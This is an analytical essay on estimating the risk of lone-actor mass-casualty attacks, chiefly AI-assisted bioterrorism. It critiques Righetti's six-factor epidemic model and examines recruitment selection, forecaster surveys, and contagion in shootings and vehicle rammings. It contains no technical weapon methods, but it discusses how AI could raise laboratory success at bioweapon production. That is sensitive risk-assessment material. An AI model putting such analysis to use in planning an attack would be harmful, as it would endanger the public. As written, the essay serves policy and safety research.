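Gambetta and Hertog reject the obvious explanation that violent groups recruit engineers for their technical skills. They found no evidence that groups generally choose recruits this way, and personal trust seemed to matter more. A few specialists usually do the technical work, while many engineers in the Palestinian group Hamas hold management positions unrelated to engineering. Groups with many engineers don't seem to have been more destructive than groups with few.

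They argue instead that the cause is a combination of frustrated ambitions and a way of thinking. Engineers in many Muslim countries faced particular social difficulties, and engineering may attract people who dislike ambiguity and want clear answers. In a 1984 survey of male academics in the United States, 46% of engineers were both conservative and religious, compared with 11% of social scientists. American students and graduates showed a similar pattern, so people with these views may choose engineering in the first place.

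The survey is indirect evidence, since hardly any conservative and religious engineers become terrorists. But the groups with few engineers suggest that technical skill isn't enough to explain the pattern. Only two of the 20 Saudi militants whose subject was known had studied engineering. Engineers were almost absent from left-wing groups in Europe, Japan and Latin America, even though many members of those groups were highly educated. *Engineers of jihad*, a later book by Gambetta and Hertog, reports that students of the social sciences and humanities were prominent among left-wing extremists.

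The relative motive rate of a skilled group can depend on which ideologies are popular at the time. An ideology that appealed to biologists, such as an extreme form of environmentalism, could raise their rate without any change in their skills or in the total number of extremists. A rate estimated from Islamist groups wouldn't reflect this effect.

### Why successful attackers don't reveal the correlation

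All these studies examine people who got into a violent group, and groups can be selective. Krueger and Malečková quote a Hamas leader who complained that it was hard to choose only a few of the "hordes of young men" asking to go on suicide missions. They suggest that groups may prefer educated recruits because education is a sign of commitment and competence.

*The Quality of Terror* (Bueno De Mesquita, 2005) models terrorist recruitment with a government, a terrorist organisation and its potential volunteers. In the model, people with little ability or education are the most likely to volunteer, and the organisation then screens the volunteers for quality. The people who carry out attacks can therefore be well educated even though educated people are less willing to join.

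The result can be misleading. In a hypothetical population of a million, for example, 100,000 people are educated, and one in 2,000 of them volunteers, compared with one in 1,000 of the rest.

| | Educated | Less educated |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Volunteers | 50 | 900 |
| Share of volunteers the group accepts | 80% | 4% |
| Members | 40 | 36 |

Educated people volunteer at about half the average rate, but they make up 53% of the members and only 10% of the population. Selection this strong could lead a researcher who knew only the members to conclude that education makes people about five times as likely as average to hold the motive.

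Islamic State (ISIS) records support part of this account. *Who Wants to Be a Suicide Bomber?* (Morris, 2020) compared recruits who volunteered for suicide attacks with those who signed up for ordinary fighting. More educated recruits were less likely to volunteer to die, which suggests that when suicide attackers are well educated, it is because leaders chose them. But everyone in the data had already joined ISIS, so the study doesn't show whether educated people were more or less likely to join. Recruits who were unwilling to die may also still have been willing to kill.

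Economic conditions also seem to affect who joins terrorist groups. In *Transnational Terrorist Recruitment*, Brockmeyer, Joubert and colleagues found that higher unemployment in a country was associated with more of its people joining ISIS. This fits Amodei's idea that people with more to lose are less willing to take part, though a pattern across countries can't show that the recruits themselves were unemployed.

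Screening isn't the only possible explanation for educated terrorists. Azam's *Educated Terrorists* offers a model in which people rationally choose to get an education even though they might later destroy its value by dying in an attack. Opinion polls, whose respondents weren't selected by recruiters, also give some reason to doubt that education reduces support for violence. In a 2001 poll of 1,357 Palestinians that Krueger and Malečková analysed, support for armed attacks on Israeli targets exceeded opposition by 68 percentage points among people with more than a secondary education, and by 46 points among people who couldn't read. But support for violence in a long-running conflict is so common that we can infer little from it about the very few people who would try to kill on a mass scale.

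Researchers can estimate the relative rate more reliably by comparing recruits with similar people who didn't join than by looking only at a list of members. *Explaining Recruitment to Extremism* develops a statistical method for this and applies it to the education and social status of Sunni men in nine countries in the Middle East and North Africa. This comparison can show who ends up in a group, but to separate willingness to join from the group's selection, researchers would also need records of the people the group turned away.

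Studying only successful lone actors selects for ability even more strictly than a recruiter does, so their education is poor evidence about the population even though nobody recruited them. Everyone who completes a difficult attack was capable of it, whether capable people are ten times more likely than average to want to attack or ten times less likely. Distinguishing these possibilities requires data on people who tried and failed, but incompetent people who gave up early are the least likely to appear in any record.

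If Bueno De Mesquita's model is right, violent groups have been turning away motivated people because they weren't able enough. A tool that made ability common would help these people, which is close to what Amodei fears. But they had volunteered to fight for a particular cause as part of an organisation, so it is less clear how many of them would attempt a mass killing alone.

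## What does a full calculation give?

Righetti's model uses numbers of people to estimate deaths per year. It covers individuals and groups of up to five people who act without direction from a state or organisation, and estimates how often one of them would cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He puts the chance at about 0.15% a year, or one such epidemic in about 670 years. The chance rises to about 1.05% a year, or one in about 95 years, after a hypothetical advance in AI and before any new safeguards.

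He defines the advance by the results of two future experiments. In one, the share of science and engineering graduates who complete a demanding laboratory project within three months rises by ten percentage points when they have help from AI. In the other, AI helps similar graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory.

He specifies 100 participants for the laboratory trial, which is probably too few. If half of them had AI and the true success rates were 1% without it and 11% with it, the expected numbers of successes would be 0.5 and 5.5. The difference would be statistically significant only about one time in three, so the trial could easily miss the advance it is meant to detect.

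### The six factors

The first factor is the number of people with the relevant education and enough money. Righetti starts with the roughly 2,600 Americans who earn a relevant biology doctorate each year. He counts 16 years' worth, which allows for smaller classes in the past and for earlier graduates whose skills are outdated, and assumes that 60% could afford the project. That gives about 25,000 people in the United States and about 100,000 worldwide, which he raises to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates. Similar calculations give 20 million science and engineering graduates and 200 million other people.

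The next factor is laboratory success, the share of people who would complete the laboratory work if they tried, given how long attackers tend to persist. Righetti's estimate of 20% for biologists is a compromise between an earlier assessment by 12 experts, which gave highly skilled individuals a 55% to 75% chance, and a later survey, whose median answers imply about 11%.

Operational success is the share of those people who would also complete every step outside the laboratory without being caught. There is no direct evidence for this, so he compares it with other difficult crimes. In one database, ten of the 48 individuals who had sought a biological weapon got one. Two of 32 plots against American presidents injured the target, and 18 of 23 sophisticated heists succeeded. These rates range from 6% to 78%, and it isn't obvious which crime is the best comparison.

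The fourth factor is the yearly motive rate, which he bases on past cases and other rare violence. The fifth is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic. For this, he multiplies three probabilities (40%, 50% and 80%) to get 16%, and rounds up to 20%. This estimate relies heavily on private conversations, so readers can't check it. The experts and forecasters he surveyed on a related question split into two groups, one near each end of the scale.

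The last factor is the number of deaths if an epidemic occurs, for which he uses an average of 2.5 million. Most of the estimates he derives from natural epidemics are between 1 million and 4.5 million. They depend heavily on a small chance of an enormous epidemic, so leaving out events with more than 100 million deaths reduces them to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

The table shows his central values for the first five factors and what they imply. An arrow marks a value that changes with the AI advance.

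| | Biologists with laboratory doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Other people with enough money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
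| *Implied capable population* | 20,000 → 40,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
| *Implied chance of an epidemic per year* | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

Of 150,000 biologists, 20% (30,000) could do the laboratory work, and 67% of those (about 20,000) could also do the rest. At 0.3 attempts per million people per year, they would cause 0.006 successful releases a year. A fifth of those would become epidemics, or 0.0012 a year, a 0.12% annual chance.

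Adding the risks from the three groups gives 0.16% a year before the advance and 1.14% after it, close to Righetti's own results. Biologists are fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model, but they account for about three quarters of the risk before the advance and about a fifth after it.

The model uses a higher motive rate for biologists than for graduates, but it assumes that within each group, capable people are as motivated as the rest. If capable graduates were half as likely to make an attempt as the average graduate, the risk from graduates would halve.

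### How much of the increase comes from the trial result?

The trial in the scenario measures only how much AI improves graduates' success in the laboratory. The other changes are Righetti's assumptions about what else would be true if AI were that helpful. Making the changes one at a time shows how much each adds.

| Change | Chance of an epidemic per year |
|---|---|
| Before the advance | 0.16% |
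| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Biologists' laboratory success doubles | 0.59% |
| Other people's laboratory success rises tenfold | 0.69% |
| Graduates and other people make twice as many attempts | 1.14% |

Only about a third of the increase follows directly from the trial result. Almost half comes from the extra attempts that Righetti assumes. Without them, the risk would rise about fourfold instead of sevenfold.

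How much doubling the attempts adds depends on the order of the changes. Before anyone's skills improved, it would have added only 0.04 percentage points, because few graduates or other people were capable. It adds 0.45 points at the end because many more people are capable by then. It would therefore be misleading to attribute half of the increase to motive and half to skill, since most of the 0.45 points requires both.

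Righetti shows the same effect with larger changes. The estimate stays below 10,000 deaths a year if only graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their motive rate rises to one per million. With both changes, it exceeds 100,000. An evaluation that measures skills and treats motives as fixed could therefore miss much of the increase.

In his simulations, the capable population grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. Multiplying the central values in the table gives a ninefold increase, from about 124,000 to 1.13 million. The results differ because he reports the median of his simulations, which needn't equal the product of the central values.

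### An ambiguous row

In his summary table, Righetti labels the operational success row as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but he uses the numbers as success rates. His text explains that biologists have the higher rate because they are better able to overcome practical obstacles, and the calculation reproduces his number of capable biologists only if 67% succeed.

The mistake is hard to notice from the baseline result. Reading the row literally would give a risk of 0.18% a year, almost the same as before, because the lower success rate for biologists and the higher one for everyone else nearly cancel out. But biologists would account for only a third of that risk, and the risk after the advance would be 2.7% instead of 1.1%.

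The value for graduates and other people is also inconsistent. It is 26% in the main tables and 33% in the summary table, and he writes in the text that he adjusted it up to 50%.

| Operational success for graduates and others | Risk per year before | Risk per year after |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 0.16% | 1.1% |
| 33% | 0.17% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 0.20% | 2.0% |

The first two values may describe the same estimate, since a skewed distribution with Righetti's range of 10% to 70% has a median of 26% and a mean of about 32%. The 50% doesn't fit this explanation and may be left over from an earlier draft, although his reason for raising the figure is good.

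### Why later stages need conditional probabilities

Righetti first estimated that about 20% of all novices would succeed operationally. But the model uses the rate among people who have already succeeded in the laboratory, so he raised the figure to allow for their greater ability.

If 1% of graduates pass the laboratory stage and the general rate of 20% applies to the next stage, 0.2% pass both. If half of those who pass the laboratory stage also pass the next, the figure is 0.5%. It can't exceed 1%, the share who pass the laboratory stage. How far it rises above 0.2% depends on why people pass that stage. If laboratory success were mostly luck, those who passed would be no more able than anyone else, and the general rate would be right.

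The correction grows with the number of stages. One of Righetti's rough estimates divides operational success into four steps, with a 30% chance of failure at each. If the steps are independent, 24% of people pass all four, but if the same 30% fail every step, 70% pass.

The AI advance creates a further complication. When only 1% of graduates can do the laboratory work, those who succeed are exceptional. When 11% can, most of them are more ordinary people who relied on AI, and they may do worse at the next stage. Suppose the original 1% have a 50% chance of operational success and the newcomers have the general rate of 20%. The average then falls to about 23%:

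(1 × 50% + 10 × 20%) ÷ 11 ≈ 23%

Righetti leaves operational success unchanged in his scenario, even though AI also helps people plan, because he assumes that the benefit of better plans roughly cancels the lower average ability of the people who reach this stage. That may be right, but it means that the second experiment in his definition of the advance has no separate effect on the result.

Some of his reviewers were not convinced by this factor. One found laboratory and operational success "too intertwined" to separate. Another warned that a good scientist may be terrible at keeping a plot secret, in which case success in the laboratory would be weak evidence of success at the next stage. A third doubted that operational success was useful to estimate, and Righetti notes that four others raised the same point.

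### Too many stages or too few

The "multiple-stage fallacy" is the mistake of making an event look unlikely by dividing it into many stages and giving each a moderate probability. In his instructions to the reviewers, Righetti says this happens because people forget to assume, when estimating each stage, that all the earlier stages have succeeded, and because they are reluctant to give any single stage a probability close to 100%.

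Small errors of this kind compound quickly. If an event needs six stages and each has a true conditional probability of 90%, the event has a 53% chance of happening. An analyst who cautiously puts each stage at 70% will get 12%, which is more than four times too low, even though no single estimate looks unreasonable.

To guard against this, Righetti asked reviewers to estimate each factor and then give a separate overall estimate, which didn't have to match the product of the factors. Several reviewers changed the result somewhat. This check is useful, but reviewers who have just seen the product are likely to give an overall estimate close to it.

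Leaving out a necessary stage produces the opposite error, overestimating the risk. If the model had stopped at laboratory success, the baseline capable population would have been 430,000 instead of 124,000, and the risk would have been 0.34% a year before the advance and 3.8% after it. It is easy to make this mistake with results from laboratory trials, which leave out the other obstacles. One reviewer thought that Righetti's model still understated the difficulty, because state weapons programmes had needed much more work after production.

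Leaving out a whole route to catastrophe makes the total too low. Righetti's model excludes larger groups, states, accidents and other kinds of weapon, so he suggests treating his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI at this level. That is reasonable given what the model excludes, but 1.05% could still overstate the risk from lone actors, since any of the factors could be too high.

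### Is 2,000 deaths a year the average?

Righetti reports about 2,000 expected deaths a year before the advance and 14,000 after it. Both figures are too low to be averages. A 0.15% chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people on average comes to 3,750 deaths a year, and a 1.05% chance comes to about 26,000.

Righetti runs a simulation that picks a random value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values and repeats this 100,000 times. Each figure is the median result, with half of the results above it and half below. He calls the 2,000 figure a median when he describes how it changes with graduates' laboratory success.

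The mean is higher because a few simulations combine a high motive rate with a very deadly epidemic. An example from his instructions to the reviewers shows how large the gap can be. An event has a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The median is no more than 100,000, but the mean is about 1.05 million, and 96% of it comes from the worst case. (His own figure of 1.4 million for the mean is an arithmetical slip.)

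His results roughly follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the number follows a bell curve. A value ten times the median is then as likely as a value a tenth of it. For this distribution:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2), where σ = ln(95th percentile ÷ 5th percentile) ÷ 3.29

Here σ (sigma) measures the spread, and 3.29 is the number of standard deviations between the two percentiles. Righetti's range for baseline deaths is 146 to 35,000 a year, so σ is about 1.67 and the mean is about 8,000 deaths a year, or about four times the median.

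The formula works well on his estimate of attempts by people with extreme beliefs, the only calculation in his appendix for which he gives both the mean and the median. Applied to the range of that estimate, the formula gives a mean 4.5 times the median, compared with 4.6 times in his simulation.

The model's inputs lead to a similar answer. The central motive rate for biologists is 0.3 per million, the median of a range from 0.03 to 3. A lognormal distribution with that median and range has a mean of about 0.8 per million. If the other groups' rates are equally uncertain, using means instead of medians raises the baseline risk from 0.16% to 0.43% a year. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that is an average of about 11,000 deaths a year.

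The yearly probability needs the same correction. If the chance of an epidemic might be 0.02% or 1.4% a year, the probability of one next year is the average of the possible chances, weighted by how likely each is. Righetti's ranges imply about 0.35% before the advance and 2.6% after it, roughly two and a half times the figures he reports.

After the advance, the same formula gives a mean of about 58,000 deaths a year instead of 14,000. The increase is then about 50,000 deaths a year, compared with the 12,000 he reports. He follows US government practice and values each death at $8.75 million, so the increase costs about $100 billion a year using his figures and over $400 billion using the means.

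The mean is the right number for weighing costs against benefits, but it is less reliable than the median. About half of it comes from the top 5% of simulations, where the evidence is weakest and the shape of the distribution matters most. If motive rates or death tolls can't get as high as a lognormal distribution allows, the mean could be much closer to the median. The choice between mean and median matters less for the relative increase in risk, which is about sevenfold either way.

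Righetti also considers a more advanced AI system that makes epidemics more likely and deadlier. He raises the chance that a release becomes an epidemic from 20% to 30% and the average number of deaths from 2.5 million to 10 million. The median rises to 52,000 deaths a year even though the number of capable people stays the same, so a model that only counted capable people would show no change in risk.

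### What the reviewers thought

Righetti asked six specialists and five superforecasters to review the model in March and April 2025. He advised them to spend about five hours on the review, and paid each specialist $1,000 and each forecaster $400. They read a draft with his reasoning, gave a range for every factor, and could revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone's estimates.

| | Righetti | All reviewers | Specialists only |
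|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic per year, before | 0.15% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Chance of an epidemic per year, after | 1.05% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Deaths per year, before | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Deaths per year, after | 14,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 |

The reviewers' medians are close to his, but this is only modest support because they had read his estimates before making their own. Some of the agreement may come from anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen. The reviewers also disagreed with each other more than the medians show. For several factors, one reviewer's entire range lay above another's.

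The specialists' figures also show why medians need careful interpretation. Their median probability triples with the AI advance, but their median number of deaths rises by only 40%, even though nothing in the scenario makes an epidemic less deadly. This may be because each median can come from a different person, so a row of medians needn't match any one specialist's opinion.

Uncertainty grew at each step of the calculation. The reviewers' typical range spanned about a factor of 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic, and 1,000 for the number of deaths.

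The reviewers also disagreed about how skill relates to motive. Four argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to become extremists, and two argued the opposite. At least one considered raising the motive rate after the AI advance but decided this would be too speculative. Leaving the rate unchanged removes almost half of the increase in Righetti's model, so this decision could explain much of the gap between his 1.05% and the reviewers' 0.6%.

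The objection that could most change the result is about the number of deaths. Righetti assumes that an epidemic would be equally deadly whoever caused it, but one reviewer expected that biologists could cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as graduates. If epidemics caused by graduates and other people killed a hundredth as many as those caused by biologists, deaths would only double with the AI advance instead of rising sevenfold. Nearly all of that doubling would come from the assumption that AI doubles biologists' success in the laboratory, which the trial in the scenario doesn't measure. The reviewer's ratio is a guess, but even a tenfold difference would cut the increase to less than threefold.

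### A larger survey

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked similar questions in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind chatbots.) The respondents had not seen Righetti's model, so anchoring can't explain any agreement with it. Righetti largely discounts their answers about motive.

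The respondents' median estimate for the baseline was about 0.3% a year, twice Righetti's figure. Their estimate rose to about 2% in the question closest to his AI scenario. He suggests that their estimates are higher partly because they include epidemics caused by laboratory accidents. Even if accidents explained the whole baseline gap, that would be only 0.15 percentage points. The gap after the AI advance is nearly a full point, and it is hard to see why AI help for attackers would make accidents so much more common. The respondents therefore probably expected more deliberate attacks than he did, or more accidents by attackers.

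The survey isn't fully independent of the model, because Righetti helped run it and used some of the answers to choose his inputs. It also doesn't check his more advanced scenario. His main text says the survey gave a similar result for that scenario, but his appendix says the survey had no equivalent question.

The respondents' overall estimate of 0.3% is compatible with their answers about individual factors only at the lowest motive rates. They put the motive rate for biologists at between one and 100 attempts per million people per year, and biologists' chance of success in the laboratory at about 11%. With the other values from Righetti's model, these answers give a yearly probability of between 0.2% and about 20% that biologists alone would cause an epidemic.

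Here, dividing the event into stages produced a higher estimate than asking about it directly, which is the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy. The most likely reason is that the respondents' motive rates were too high. Their overall estimate of 0.3% isn't necessarily right either, since they had no record of such epidemics to base it on.

The Institute's later forecasts suggest a weaker link between skill and risk. Forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a repeat of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial showed a fivefold uplift, whereas the risk in the 2025 survey rose nearly sevenfold. These answers don't necessarily conflict, because the two questions described different tests and a ten-point gain from a base of 1% is an elevenfold uplift. In Righetti's model, raising only the graduates' laboratory success fivefold would increase the risk by about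 75%, close to the doubling forecasters expected.

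## Do people attempt such attacks independently of one another?

Bostrom's argument that someone will almost certainly act once enough people have the means depends on each person deciding independently. The formula 1 − e^(−λ) for the chance of at least one attack also depends on this.

The expected number of attacks is the sum of each person's risk, whether or not people influence one another. So a small risk that Amodei describes as "added up across millions of people" gives the right expected number even if every attacker copies the last one. But the chance that at least one attack happens can then be much lower than the formula implies.

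### Do mass shootings spread by imitation?

Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where mass shootings are common enough to study statistically. *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2015) analysed 232 killings of four or more people between 2006 and 2013 and 188 school shootings between 1998 and 2013. In its model, attacks happen at a background rate, and each attack raises the chance of another by an amount that fades exponentially. The paper tested whether this model fitted the dates of the attacks better than one without contagion.

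Towers and colleagues found that each mass killing with a firearm seemed to trigger 0.30 more on average (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.56), and each school shooting 0.22 more (0.10 to 0.42). The effect lasted about 13 days. Attacks that were close in time weren't especially close geographically. This would make sense if national news coverage spread the idea, but the researchers didn't test that explanation.

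They found no significant contagion among shootings that killed at most three people, and suggested that these are too common to be sensational. But the estimate for those shootings was 0.28, almost the same as for mass killings, with an interval from zero to 0.62, so the data don't show that the smaller shootings are less contagious.

Random events also come in clusters. Macmillan Learning's *Could Mass Killings Be Contagious?* (2016) gives the example of wartime London, where people saw patterns in German bombing that was later found to be random. Mass killings with firearms happened about every 12.5 days in Towers and colleagues' data. Even if they were independent, about one in seven would be followed by another within two days. In January 2023, a gunman killed 11 people in Monterey Park, California, and another killed seven in Half Moon Bay two days later. The Trace (2023), a news outlet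 that covers gun violence, found no clear evidence that the first attack inspired the second.

Two other teams looked for contagion in similar data and didn't find it. *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, by Lankford and Tomek, compared the real clusters with those in 500 simulations that used random dates. *Random Acts of Violence?*, by Douglas King and Sheldon Jacobson, examined 323 mass killings between 2006 and 2016. Within each type of killing, such as family or public killings, the time since the last one didn't seem to help predict the next. Towers blamed the disagreement on grouping dates into intervals instead of using exact dates. According to The Trace, her model also predicted the pattern in several years of new data.

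The Trace describes two studies of whether news coverage leads to more shootings, with conflicting results. Michael Jetter and Jay Walker counted segments about shootings on a national evening news programme. They used natural disasters, which push other stories off the air, to separate the effect of coverage from its causes. Fewer shootings followed when disasters crowded out coverage of shootings. James Alan Fox, a criminologist, and four co-authors measured coverage in newspapers, on television and on a wire service, and considered mass shootings in public places separately. Coverage jumped after a public shooting, but they found no sign that the extra coverage led to more shootings. Their sample was small, so they could have missed a modest effect.

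Fox also points out that attacks can cluster without any imitation. School shootings, for instance, happen only when schools are open. Towers and colleagues adjusted for seasons and days of the week, but attacks may have other causes in common. Knowing whether imitation or a shared cause is responsible is important for preventing attacks, but less important for the formula, because either one makes attacks less independent than the formula assumes.

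Higher estimates exist, but they are less reliable. *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes* (Boyd and Molyneux, 2021) drops the assumption that contagion fades exponentially and estimates that each shooting triggers between 0.46 and 0.90 others, depending on which of four data sets is used. In one data set, 90% of the triggered shootings came within two weeks, while in another, 98% came later than that. The model keeps the background rate constant, so if shootings become more common for some other reason, the estimate of contagion is likely to include part of that increase. Boyd and Molyneux suggest letting the background rate vary.

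An attack that takes longer to prepare should take longer to imitate. In *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States*, Diouane and Silver (2026) cite research on killers who modelled themselves on a specific earlier killer. Nearly 80% of them attacked more than a year after their role model, and the average gap was about eight years. A study that looks for effects within two weeks would miss almost all of this imitation. Diouane and Silver suspect that public mass shootings need too much planning to spread quickly, so they study whether attackers die at the scene, which an attacker can decide in seconds. They find some short-term influence on that decision, though their data cover only 200 shootings in 58 years.

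The evidence for short-term contagion is therefore mixed, while the evidence that some killers copy others is much stronger. These findings are compatible because, as *When severe violence becomes a script* explains, studies of attack dates test whether the total number of attacks rises, while studies of individual cases test whether one offender influenced another. If people who would have killed anyway copy a famous method, the method spreads without increasing the number of attacks.

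### How a capability can go unused for decades

Amodei similarly observes in a footnote that serial killers were very common in the 1970s and 1980s, and that new ones often copied famous ones. In the 1990s and 2000s, serial killers became less common and mass shootings more common. He sees no technological change behind this shift and compares it to a "grotesque sort of fad". He gives no figures, and serial killing may have declined for other reasons, such as better policing.

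Vehicle attacks are better documented. *'I did my bit'* (Miller and Hayward, 2019) collects 125 incidents between 1999 and 2017 in which drivers deliberately hit people. Such attacks were sporadic until 2014, though cars had been common for decades. A wave then began in Israel and the West Bank, and a second followed in Europe and North America. In 2016, vehicle attacks caused just over half of all deaths from terrorism in Western countries.

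Miller and Hayward argue that the attacks' timing doesn't match that of the jihadist propaganda journalists often blamed. An al-Qaeda magazine encouraged such attacks in 2010, more than four years before the first high-profile ones in Western cities. An Islamic State magazine did the same in November 2016, after the wave in Israel and the deadliest attack in Europe, in Nice. The idea that better security elsewhere pushed terrorists towards easier targets doesn't explain a sudden rise in the 2010s either, because security had been improving since the 1970s.

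They conclude that the act spread by imitation, helped by modern media. As evidence, they note that the drivers had little in common and included jihadists, people who hated Muslims, and people with no political aim. Only 14.5% of 62 lone attackers in Israel and the West Bank had previously taken part in terrorism. In June 2017, a man with no history of extremism drove a van into worshippers near a London mosque and said it was revenge for an attack on London Bridge 16 days earlier. A count of known extremists made a year before would probably not have included him.

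Miller and Hayward reach this conclusion partly by ruling out alternatives, and a shared cause, such as the rise of Islamic State, could explain part of the pattern. They also had to rely more on their own media searches for 2017, when journalists were paying close attention to such attacks. But Brian Michael Jenkins and Bruce Butterworth found a similar rise in a separate analysis for the Mineta Transportation Institute, a transport research centre in California. They counted 16 vehicle attacks between 1973 and 2007, and 30 in 2017 and the first four months of 2018.

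Someone estimating the rate in 2007 from the previous 35 years would have expected about one attack every two years. At that rate, there would have been 0.6 attacks in the 16 months from January 2017, but there were 30. The rate rose because a larger share of the people able to drive into a crowd tried it. The number of such people hadn't grown fiftyfold, and the act hadn't become much easier. The formula can describe this change afterwards by using a higher motive rate, but it couldn't have predicted it.

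A wave of attacks may also persist. Miller and Hayward expected vehicle attacks to become less prominent and give way to another form of attack (University of Kent, *Rise in vehicle attacks a ‘social virus’ spread by media networks*). But Jenkins and Butterworth (2025), in *Is It Time to Think Seriously About Vehicle Ramming Attacks?*, counted 15 attacks worldwide in six months, a slightly higher rate than in 2017 and early 2018, although the two counts may use different criteria. The Mineta Transportation Institute reports that attacks have gradually become more common in the United States, and that they come in clusters.

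A skill needed for catastrophic misuse could follow the same course. If it spread and years passed without an attack, that would not show that nobody would ever use it. The comparison is limited because driving into a crowd takes almost no preparation, while most people who tried to imitate a much harder attack would give up or fail. A wave of such attempts would probably build over years.

### What bursts do to the arithmetic

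The negative binomial distribution is often used to describe events that come in bursts. Suppose the rate of attacks changes at random at the start of each decade, and attacks happen independently at that rate within the decade. The dispersion, k, determines how much the rate varies between decades. If k is large, every decade has nearly the same rate and the usual formula works. If k is 0.1, the rate is less than a hundredth of its average in about half of all decades, and more than three times its average in about one decade in eleven.

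The chance of at least one attack is then

1 − (1 + λ/k)^(−k)

where λ is still the expected number. For λ = 1 and k = 0.1, this is 1 − 11^(−0.1), or 21%.

| Attacks in a decade | Independent | In bursts (k = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 79% |
| One | 37% | 7% |
| Two to four | 26% | 7% |
| Five or more | 0.4% | 7% |

Both columns have an expected number of one attack per decade. The bursts make an attack-free decade about twice as likely and a decade with five or more attacks about 18 times as likely. For the same expected number, bursts make catastrophe less likely if a single attack would be enough to cause one. If devastating civilization would take many attacks, as in Bostrom's example of people who each destroy one city, bursts can make that outcome more likely.

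Nobody has measured k for attacks of this kind, and 0.1 represents strong clustering. The mass-shooting research suggests weaker clustering. If each attack triggers 0.3 others on average, and those trigger more at the same rate, the average cluster has 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 1.4 attacks. An expected total of one attack then means an expected 0.7 clusters, and the chance of at least one attack is 1 − e^(−0.7), or 50%. Each attack would have to trigger about 0.76 others to bring the chance down to 21%. That is within Boyd and Molyneux's range, but well above Towers and colleagues' estimate.

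The effect also depends on where the expected number of attacks comes from. An estimate based on all past attacks already includes imitators, so the usual formula overstates the chance of at least one attack. If the estimate includes only people who would act without an example, the formula gives the right chance of at least one attack, and imitation adds later attacks.

Bursts also make a record with no successful attacks less reassuring. When three successes are expected over 30 years, the chance of seeing none is 5% if attacks are independent, but 71% if they come in bursts (with k = 0.1 for the whole 30 years).

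### Why a large population doesn't remove the uncertainty

Even if no attacker has heard of any other, an analyst may not be able to treat attacks as independent, because the motive rate is uncertain and an error in it affects the estimate for everyone at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the expected number of attacks in a decade is ten, and a 90% chance that it is zero. The average is one, but the chance of at least one attack is only about 10%.

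A larger population wouldn't change this. With twice as many people, the expected number would be either 20 or zero, and the chance of an attack would still be 10%.

A large population averages out differences between individuals. If each of 8 billion people independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being motivated, the number of motivated people will almost certainly be within a few hundred of 8,000. But if the true rate is one in 100 million, the number will be close to 80, and a larger population won't correct the error in the assumed rate. Righetti applies one uncertain motive rate to each of his three groups. His baseline chance of an epidemic runs from 0.02% to 1.4% a year, a seventyfold range. If the groups were ten times larger, both ends of the range would rise, but the ratio between them would stay about the same.

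Over a long period, it makes a big difference whether the rate varies over time or is fixed but unknown. In each row of the next table, the expected number of attacks is one per decade.

| | Chance of an attack in one decade | Chance in ten decades |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attacks at a known rate | 63% | 99.995% |
| Bursts, with a new rate each decade (k = 0.1) | 21% | 91% |
| Fixed rate (10% chance of ten per decade, 90% chance of zero) | 10% | 10% |

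The claim that someone will eventually act holds in the first two rows, although an attack takes longer in the second. In the third row it is probably false, because if the rate is zero, waiting makes no difference. A rate of exactly zero is hard to believe, since groups such as Aum have existed. But if the low rate is one attack per thousand years instead of zero, the chance over ten decades rises only to about 19%.

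The last two rows also differ in what an analyst can infer from a quiet decade. If the rate is fixed, a quiet decade almost rules out the higher value, because the chance of no attacks when ten are expected is about one in 22,000. If the rate changes every decade, a quiet decade is no evidence about the next one. An analyst who sees only a quiet decade can't tell which case applies.

### How a first attack changes the odds

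All these calculations assume that society carries on as before after an attack, which the history of hijacking shows is unrealistic. Hijackers in the late 1960s and early 1970s seem to have inspired one another. Miller and Hayward quote the writer Brendan Koerner, who reports that many hijackers said in prison that news footage of earlier hijackings had intrigued them. Governments responded with airport controls in the 1970s.

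The first response to the September 2001 hijackings came in less than two hours. Passengers on the fourth plane learned by telephone about the other crashes and fought back, and the plane crashed before it reached its target. Governments then required stronger cockpit doors and stricter screening. Anyone who tried to repeat the attack a year later would have faced prepared crews, passengers who expected the worst, and a locked cockpit door. The three planes that hit their targets are therefore a poor basis for estimating the chance that later attempts would succeed.

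Suppose attacks happen at a rate of one every two years until the first one, and the rate then changes.

| After the first attack | Chance of at least one attack in ten years | Expected number in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The rate stays the same | 99% | 5.0 |
| Controls cut the rate by 90% | 99% | 1.4 |
| Imitation doubles the rate | 99% | 9.0 |

How people respond to the first attack has a large effect on the expected number of attacks, but it can't affect the chance of the first one. Forecasting total deaths therefore requires an assumption about that response, while forecasting whether any attack will happen doesn't.

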